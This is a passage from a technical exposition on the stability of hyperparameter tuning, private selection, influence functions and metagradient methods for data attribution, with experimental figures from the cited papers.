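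Wang and colleagues use a quadratic loss with at least one hill-like direction, and two validation sets that differ in one example. That example's input vector points one way along the steepest hill in one set and the opposite way in the other. With a constant outer learning rate c, the final hyper-parameters differ by an amount of order (1 + cH)ᵀ/m, where H grows exponentially with K. With rates of c/t, the difference lies between orders T^(ln(1 + cH))/m and T^(cH)/m, which are close when cH is small. They conclude that uniform stability can't explain more about this algorithm than it already has. Their example has no limit M on the loss, so it doesn't contradict the ceiling of MT/m. They also point out that poor stability doesn't imply a large gap. The two candidates with predictions of 0.6 and 0.3 are an example of poor stability without a large gap. *On the Stability and Generalization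 of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization* (2026) extends the stability analysis to problems whose inner loop minimises a loss over one set of parameters and maximises it over another.

In February 2026, Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked instead at the gradient that the outer loop follows. Its error has a bias, because K steps do not finish the training, and a variance, because another sample or another split of the data would give a different gradient. For strongly convex training losses, they bound the variance by

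2L²((1 + H/μ)²/n + 1/m),

where L, H and μ now describe the losses before any tuning. The number of steps does not appear. With L = 1, H/μ = 10, 8,000 training examples and 2,000 validation examples, the training term is 0.030 and the validation term 0.001, so enlarging only the validation set would barely change the bound.

To address this, they split the data at random several times, compute the gradient on each split, and follow the average. They divide the variance bound by the number of splits, which assumes the splits are independent, but the splits reuse the same examples. Averaging can remove the noise from splitting, but not the noise from having one finite dataset. In their tests, more splits helped only up to a point. On one dataset, the test loss rose again beyond 20 splits, and they recommend using 5 or 10.

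Their experiments also show how much the inner loop can matter. When each weight of a support vector machine had its own penalty, ordinary gradient-based tuning reached 82.0% test accuracy on a heart dataset of 100 examples with K = 64, but only 71.2% with K = 256. On a dataset of 6,000 examples, the same increase in K raised accuracy from 90.6% to 95.5%. An online version of the averaging method reached 84.7% on the heart dataset and 97.7% on the larger one, but it also updates the hyper-parameters after every training step, so averaging may not explain the whole improvement.

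A cleaner comparison adds the averaging to an existing tuning method, VPBGD. With half of 8,000 training images mislabelled, the averaging raised test accuracy from 85.1% to 87.6% for a linear classifier and from 91.8% to 93.2% for a small network. With another method, IAPTT-GM, the gains were 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. However, the averaged versions also moved training images that looked correctly labelled into the validation data, which may account for part of the gain.

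### Randomised selection

A user who needs the choice itself to be stable can make it at random, favouring candidates with low validation errors. The exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy, picks candidate t with probability proportional to

exp(−εm·R̂ₜ/(2M)),

where R̂ₜ is its validation error. One changed validation example moves each R̂ₜ by at most M/m, so it changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε. The choice is therefore ε-differentially private with respect to V, and its uniform stability on validation is at most Mε. In the example with predictions of 0.6 and 0.3, setting ε = 0.03 makes both choices about equally likely near the tie. The changed label shifts their probabilities by only 0.2 percentage points, and the expected loss on a new label of 1 changes by less than 0.001 instead of 0.33.

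Randomisation can raise the expected validation error of the chosen candidate above the lowest by up to 2M ln T/(εm), which is 0.03 for 100 candidates and 10,000 validation examples. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest validation error already has a generalisation gap of at most 0.015 in this case, so randomisation is not worthwhile for generalisation alone and is mainly useful for privacy.

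Privacy is harder to achieve when every trial also trains on the private records. If each trial is ε-differentially private, simple accounting gives a total privacy bound of Tε for T trials. Earlier procedures for private tuning, including one by Chaudhuri and Vinterbo from 2013, worked only in restricted settings with few candidates, according to *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (2021). Liu and Talwar's more general solution, in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018), is to run a random number of trials and release only the best.

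To see why this works, suppose that after each trial the search stops with probability γ, and each trial picks its setting at random. Let p be the probability that a single trial produces the result y, and a the probability that it produces a better one. Summing over all possible numbers of trials, the probability that the search returns y is

γp / ((γ + (1 − γ)a)(γ + (1 − γ)(a + p))).

p, a and a + p are all probabilities of events in a single trial, so changing one record changes each by a factor of at most e^ε. The expression therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε), however many trials the search runs on average. With a fixed number of trials, y wins only if no other trial beats it. The probability of that is a product with a factor for every other trial, so the changes can multiply. For an average of 100 trials with ε = 0.01 each, the random stopping rule gives a total ε of 0.03,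 compared with 1 from adding up ε over the trials.

Papernot and Steinke, in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021), extended the analysis to other distributions for the number of trials. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) gives an example whose true privacy loss almost equals their general bound, so a substantially better guarantee would need further assumptions. In practice, a search with γ = 0.01 has a 10% chance of stopping within ten trials, and *Revisiting Hyperparameter Tuning with Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that such an unpredictable number of trials makes it hard to guarantee a good model. The practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) adds that common search methods choose each trial based on earlier ones, which makes the trials interdependent.

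If a user reports only the winning run, its stability or privacy guarantee is calculated as if the setting had been fixed in advance, even though the data may have determined it. In the two-candidate example, the reported stability would be 0.02 or 0.01, while the true figure for the whole procedure is at least 0.33. The chosen setting can even reveal a record. Someone who knows 9,999 of the validation labels, 4,500 of them equal to 1, can work out the last label from whether the user chose λ = 0 or λ = 1.

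### Planning the search

By the bound for picking a winner, m = M² ln T/(2g²) validation examples are enough to keep the expected gap to at most g when choosing among T candidates. With M = 1 and g = 0.01, that is about 23,000 examples for 100 candidates and 46,000 for 10,000. Squaring the number of candidates only doubles this number, while halving g quadruples it. Someone with a few thousand validation examples can therefore try many settings from a list fixed in advance, but should not read much into small differences between the best ones.

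With gradient-based tuning, V is in effect a second training set and should be larger for longer searches. Wang and colleagues point out that moving examples from S to V improves the stability bound but leaves fewer for training, which usually raises the validation error. Many people avoid losing training examples by retraining on all the data after choosing a setting, but then, as in cross-validation, the validation error was measured on a different predictor from the one they keep.

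The outer search also needs a stopping rule, which can't rely on the validation loss because that loss may keep falling after the test loss has started to rise. The user can detect the rise with a third set of examples that the search never uses. If the user records the loss on 2,000 such examples at 100 points in the search and keeps the setting with the lowest loss, the bound for picking a winner applies again, with an expected gap of at most 0.034. The bound also applies to a rule that stops the search as soon as this loss rises, because that rule still returns one of the same 100 settings.

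The final error estimate should come from a test set that played no part in any of these choices. The size of the test set then determines the estimate's accuracy, regardless of how many settings the user tried. The test set can also be used to estimate the error of a predictor retrained on all the other data, which the validation error does not measure. If the user changes a setting because the test result is disappointing, the test set becomes validation data, and an unbiased estimate of the new predictor's risk requires fresh examples.

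## Training as a smooth function of its inputs

Deleting a training example is a discrete change. If each example has a weight, we can make the change gradual by lowering that weight continuously to zero, and training becomes a function of n continuous weights. If that function is differentiable, its derivative may predict the effect of a deletion without retraining.

### Example weights and influence functions

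Let wᵢ multiply the loss on the i-th training example, and let θ be the model's parameters. Regularised ERM then returns the θ that minimises

F(θ, w) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ) + λ‖θ‖².

Ordinary training has every weight equal to 1. Deleting the i-th example moves its weight from 1 to 0. (The other losses are still divided by n, as in the earlier stability proof.)

Suppose the loss is convex and twice differentiable in θ. At the minimum, the gradient of F is zero:

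(1/n) Σ wⱼ ∇ℓ(θ, zⱼ) + 2λθ = 0.

This must stay true as wᵢ changes, so θ has to move. Differentiating with respect to wᵢ gives

Q · dθ/dwᵢ + (1/n) ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ) = 0,

where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to θ. The penalty guarantees that Q has an inverse. Deletion changes the weight by −1, so the parameters after deletion are approximately

θ∖i ≈ θ + (1/n) Q⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ),

and the loss at a test point z changes by approximately

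(1/n) ∇ℓ(θ, z) · Q⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, zᵢ).

This is the influence-function approximation, an old statistical tool that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017. The penalty gives F a curvature of at least 2λ in every direction, so for an L-Lipschitz loss the predicted change is at most L²/(2λn), which matches the removal stability bound proved earlier. The bound holds for every example and test point, while the influence function estimates the change for a particular pair.

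For the mean of 100 labels, the approximation gets worse as more labels are deleted. Deleting k labels moves the mean by an amount proportional to k/(100 − k), but the first-order approximation replaces this factor with k/100, which is 1% too small for one label and 20% too small for twenty. For twenty labels, adding the second-order term of the Taylor series gives 96% of the true change, and adding the third-order term gives 99%. *JAWS* (2022) uses such higher-order approximations, assuming that θ is a local minimum and that the objective has enough continuous derivatives and is strongly convex near θ.

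### Approximate leave-one-out error

Applying the formula to each training example gives an approximate leave-one-out error from a single fit. *Approximate Cross-validation* (2020) compares this method, which inverts one matrix, with a more careful one that inverts a different matrix for each omitted example. It proves that the two nearly agree under suitable conditions on the loss and penalty. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) bounds the error of the linear approximation for finite samples and shows that the approximation becomes accurate as n grows, for any fixed number of omitted examples.

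Ridge regression has an exact leave-one-out formula, so we can calculate the error of the influence-function approximation. If example i has residual r and leverage h, the exact leave-one-out residual is r/(1 − h), and the influence function gives r(1 + h). The approximation is therefore 1 − h² times the exact value. At a leverage of 0.1 it is 1% too small, and at 0.9 it gives 1.9r instead of 10r.

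This can bias the choice of λ, because a weaker penalty means higher leverage. In the earlier example with five data points, the exact leave-one-out error is 2.90 for λ = 0 and 2.37 for λ = 2. The approximate values are 2.52 and 2.28. λ = 2 has the lower error either way, but the approximation roughly halves the difference and makes weak regularisation look better than it is.

### Failure in neural networks

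Neural networks violate most of the conditions. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, Q may have no inverse, and retraining can end in a different valley of the loss.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with actual retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, they could compute Q exactly, so any mismatch could not come from approximating it. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth also lowered it. These figures come from the test point with the highest loss and the most influential sixth of the training examples, so they may not be typical.

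Weight decay helps here by adding curvature, as in the convex proof. But Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) note in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that regularisation does not make the estimates robust in all cases.

### Small and smooth responses

Let g(t) be the model's output at some input when the i-th example has weight t. Stability bounds |g(0) − g(1)|, the change in output when the example is removed, while smoothness bounds how fast the slope of g changes. If the slope changes by at most B per unit of weight, the derivative at t = 1 approximates the change in output with an error of at most B/2.

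A learning algorithm can be stable without being a smooth function of its training set. One example is an algorithm that outputs the mean of 10,000 labels between 0 and 1, rounded to three decimal places. Deleting a label changes the output by 0 or 0.001, so the algorithm is very stable. But the derivative is zero wherever it exists, so an estimate based on it would be zero even when the output changes.

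A learned function can also vary smoothly with the weights on the training examples and still change a lot when one example is deleted. A weighted version of the earlier memoriser outputs wᵢyᵢ at the i-th training input and 0 everywhere else, where wᵢ is the example's weight and yᵢ is its label, either 1 or −1. Deleting the example takes wᵢ from 1 to 0, which moves the output there from yᵢ to 0, exactly as the derivative predicts. Like the original, the weighted memoriser fits its training data perfectly and has a large generalisation gap.

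### Exact gradients through a training run

The influence-function formula needs a minimum to differentiate, and it can't be used to find the effect of the learning rate, which does not appear in F. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) instead differentiates through the training run, whether or not it ends at a minimum.

They collect the inputs of interest in a vector u, which might hold example weights, pixel values or a learning rate for each step. The training function is

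f(u) = φ(A(u)),

where A trains the model and φ measures something about it, such as its validation loss. They call the gradient of f with respect to u the metagradient.

Training is a sequence of updates sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, u), where the state sₜ holds the parameters and anything else the optimiser remembers. By the chain rule,

∇f(u) = Σₜ (∂φ/∂sₜ₊₁) · (∂hₜ/∂u), with ∂φ/∂sₜ = (∂φ/∂sₜ₊₁) · (∂hₜ/∂sₜ).

The calculation works backwards from the last state, so it needs every state in reverse order. With Adam, a common optimiser that keeps two running averages per parameter, one state of a model with two billion parameters takes about 24 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Storing every state of a 1,024-step run would take about 25 terabytes.

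The REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and recomputes the rest. It divides the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, saves k states within it, and keeps subdividing until it has consecutive states to differentiate through. It deletes those states and moves back to the preceding stretch. For a run of T training steps, this requires about k log_k(T) stored states and T log_k(T) extra steps. For T = 1,024, k = 32 requires about 64 stored states and 2,048 extra steps, while k = 2 requires about 20 states and 10,240 extra steps.

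The gradient is exact up to rounding if the rerun reproduces the original run, so the user must fix the order of the data and every other source of randomness. Differentiating through an update that itself contains a gradient also adds computation. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that, in practice, one metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

### Measuring smoothness with three runs

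A derivative can be exact and still not help to improve f. With standard training routines, Engstrom and colleagues often got metagradients that were infinite, or finite but unhelpful. They traced the problem to training functions whose slope changes too quickly, and proposed a test for this that does not require computing metagradients.

Choose a direction v and a small step h, and train with inputs u, u + hv and u + 2hv. The metasmoothness of f in that direction is

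|f(u + 2hv) − 2f(u + hv) + f(u)| / h²,

an estimate of the second derivative. Despite the name, a lower value means a smoother function.

A second measure, on which higher is better, is used to compare training routines. Each parameter of the trained model scores 1 if it moved in the same direction in both steps, and −1 if it turned back. The result is the average of these scores, weighted by how far each parameter ended up from where it started. If one parameter goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 1 to 0.5, the weights are 2 and 0.5, and the result is (2 − 0.5)/2.5 = 0.6.

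Multiplying every movement by 1,000 leaves this score unchanged, so it does not measure stability. It also gives zero weight to a parameter that goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, although that response is far from smooth, and it tests only one direction from one starting point. Even so, the score strongly predicted how far metagradients could change the validation loss.

The main trial used ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The inputs were changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images. Training became smoother with a wider network, a smaller final output, and batch normalisation (which rescales the values in a layer) before each nonlinearity instead of after it. Batch size also affected smoothness. A later experiment also used average pooling instead of max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch.

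In that experiment, the smooth version was slightly less accurate than the standard version, with 92.4% test accuracy compared with 92.8%. For language models, the important settings were the peak learning rate and a constant inside the square root in Adam's update. Training was not smooth if the peak rate was much too high or much too low. Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as a fixed starting point. The derivative then excludes whatever the model learned from the data in those steps.

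### What metagradients achieved

Engstrom and colleagues first used metagradients to choose training data. They estimated how a small increase in each example's weight would change the loss on a target task, added or removed copies of examples accordingly, then retrained and repeated the process. On DataComp-small, a contest to select training data for an image-and-text model from 12.8 million candidates, they beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten unfiltered data.

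They also selected training data from 270,679 examples to teach Gemma-2B, a small language model, to follow instructions. The table gives its accuracy on a reasoning test (BBH) and a knowledge test (MMLU). LESS is an earlier selection method.

| Training data | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by metagradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

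The gains are modest, and the selection showed signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because it tuned one count per training example to fit 23 target examples for BBH and 57 for MMLU.

In a data poisoning experiment, changing 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point. The same altered images lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% under the standard, less smooth version of training, so smoothness was not the main source of the vulnerability.

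This result also gives a lower bound on instability. Replacing the images one at a time produces a chain of 1,000 neighbouring datasets, and the error rate rises by about 0.14 over the chain. At least one replacement must therefore raise it by 0.00014 or more, which is almost six times 1/n. Ordinary random replacements would presumably raise it far less.

For learning rates, 50 metagradient steps from a flat schedule matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules in a grid search. Each step takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 50 steps are equivalent to 150 to 250 runs. But the steps must run one after another, whereas a grid search can run on many machines at once. The researchers advise against using metagradients for a handful of well-studied hyper-parameters.

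### Predicting the effect of removing data

When the inputs are the weights on the training examples, the metagradient is the exact influence function of the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, uses these influences to predict how removing training examples will change the loss on one test example, by adding up the influences of the removed examples. To test it, they removed random subsets of the training set, retrained with the same random seed, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

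With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed grew towards 20%, as expected from a linear approximation.

MAGIC needs a separate metagradient for every test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation because one backward pass can differentiate any weighted sum of test losses. The paper's SPELL method chooses sums that help predict the results of retraining, while its MAGE method chooses sums that help recover the individual influences. The table shows the average rank correlations for 500 test examples, using a language model with 92 million parameters fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories.

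| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Language model, 1% removed | Language model, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.909 | 0.778 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.454 | 0.371 | 0.545 | 0.549 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.343 | 0.257 | 0.434 | 0.435 |

The derivative's predictions were almost perfect for a short fine-tuning run and noticeably worse for a network trained from scratch. Using a fifth of the passes roughly halved the correlation, so methods that use fewer passes are suitable for rough screening but not for predicting individual losses.

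Random removal is also a fairly easy test, because a random subset rarely contains all the examples of one kind. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) tried a harder case with microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to produce names. The linear approximation poorly predicted how removing all 18 training names that contain the letter x would change the loss on "max". Adding second- and third-order terms gave much better predictions.

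Gunn's method stores higher derivatives in random directions, and unlike MAGIC, it does not require the user to specify the output of interest in advance. For a fixed number of deletions, the method can make the error as small as desired, but halving the error takes about four times as much computation and storage. The guarantee requires what Gunn calls stability, a stricter condition than any definition of stability used so far. The terms of the Taylor series must shrink rapidly, so the response must be limited in size and smooth. Microgpt seemed to satisfy this condition after changes to its activation function and to the constant in Adam. Whether the condition holds for large models is unknown.

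Other recent work applies metagradients to larger or more specialised problems. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) differentiates through segments of a training run instead of the whole run, which makes it possible to weight data when the model is larger or the data arrives over time. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate how much each demonstration helps an imitation-learning system.

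### Choosing settings for a predictable response

A user who expects to ask which examples caused a behaviour, or how the model would behave without them, has a reason to choose smoother settings. The three-run test takes little enough compute to include in a hyper-parameter search, and on CIFAR-10 the smoother settings reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The resulting predictions apply to one run with one random seed, so the user has to average over several seeds to learn about the algorithm in general.

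Smoothness alone does not bound the generalisation gap, as the weighted memoriser shows. The derivatives could in principle help to estimate the gap, by approximating how much the loss on each training example would rise if that example were removed from the training set. The average of these increases is the leave-one-out error minus the empirical risk. MAGIC would need one metagradient per training example. Ilyas and Engstrom report 15 minutes per metagradient for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor, so 50,000 training examples would take about 17 months.

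The estimate would also be least reliable for memorised examples, which matter most. If a network fits a training label exactly, the gradient of the squared error on that example is zero, so the linear approximation predicts that deleting the example would not raise its loss. If the network memorised the example, the true increase can be large. The experiments measured how accurately the estimate predicts test losses after random removals, and high accuracy on that task does not carry over to leave-one-out error in networks that fit their training data perfectly.
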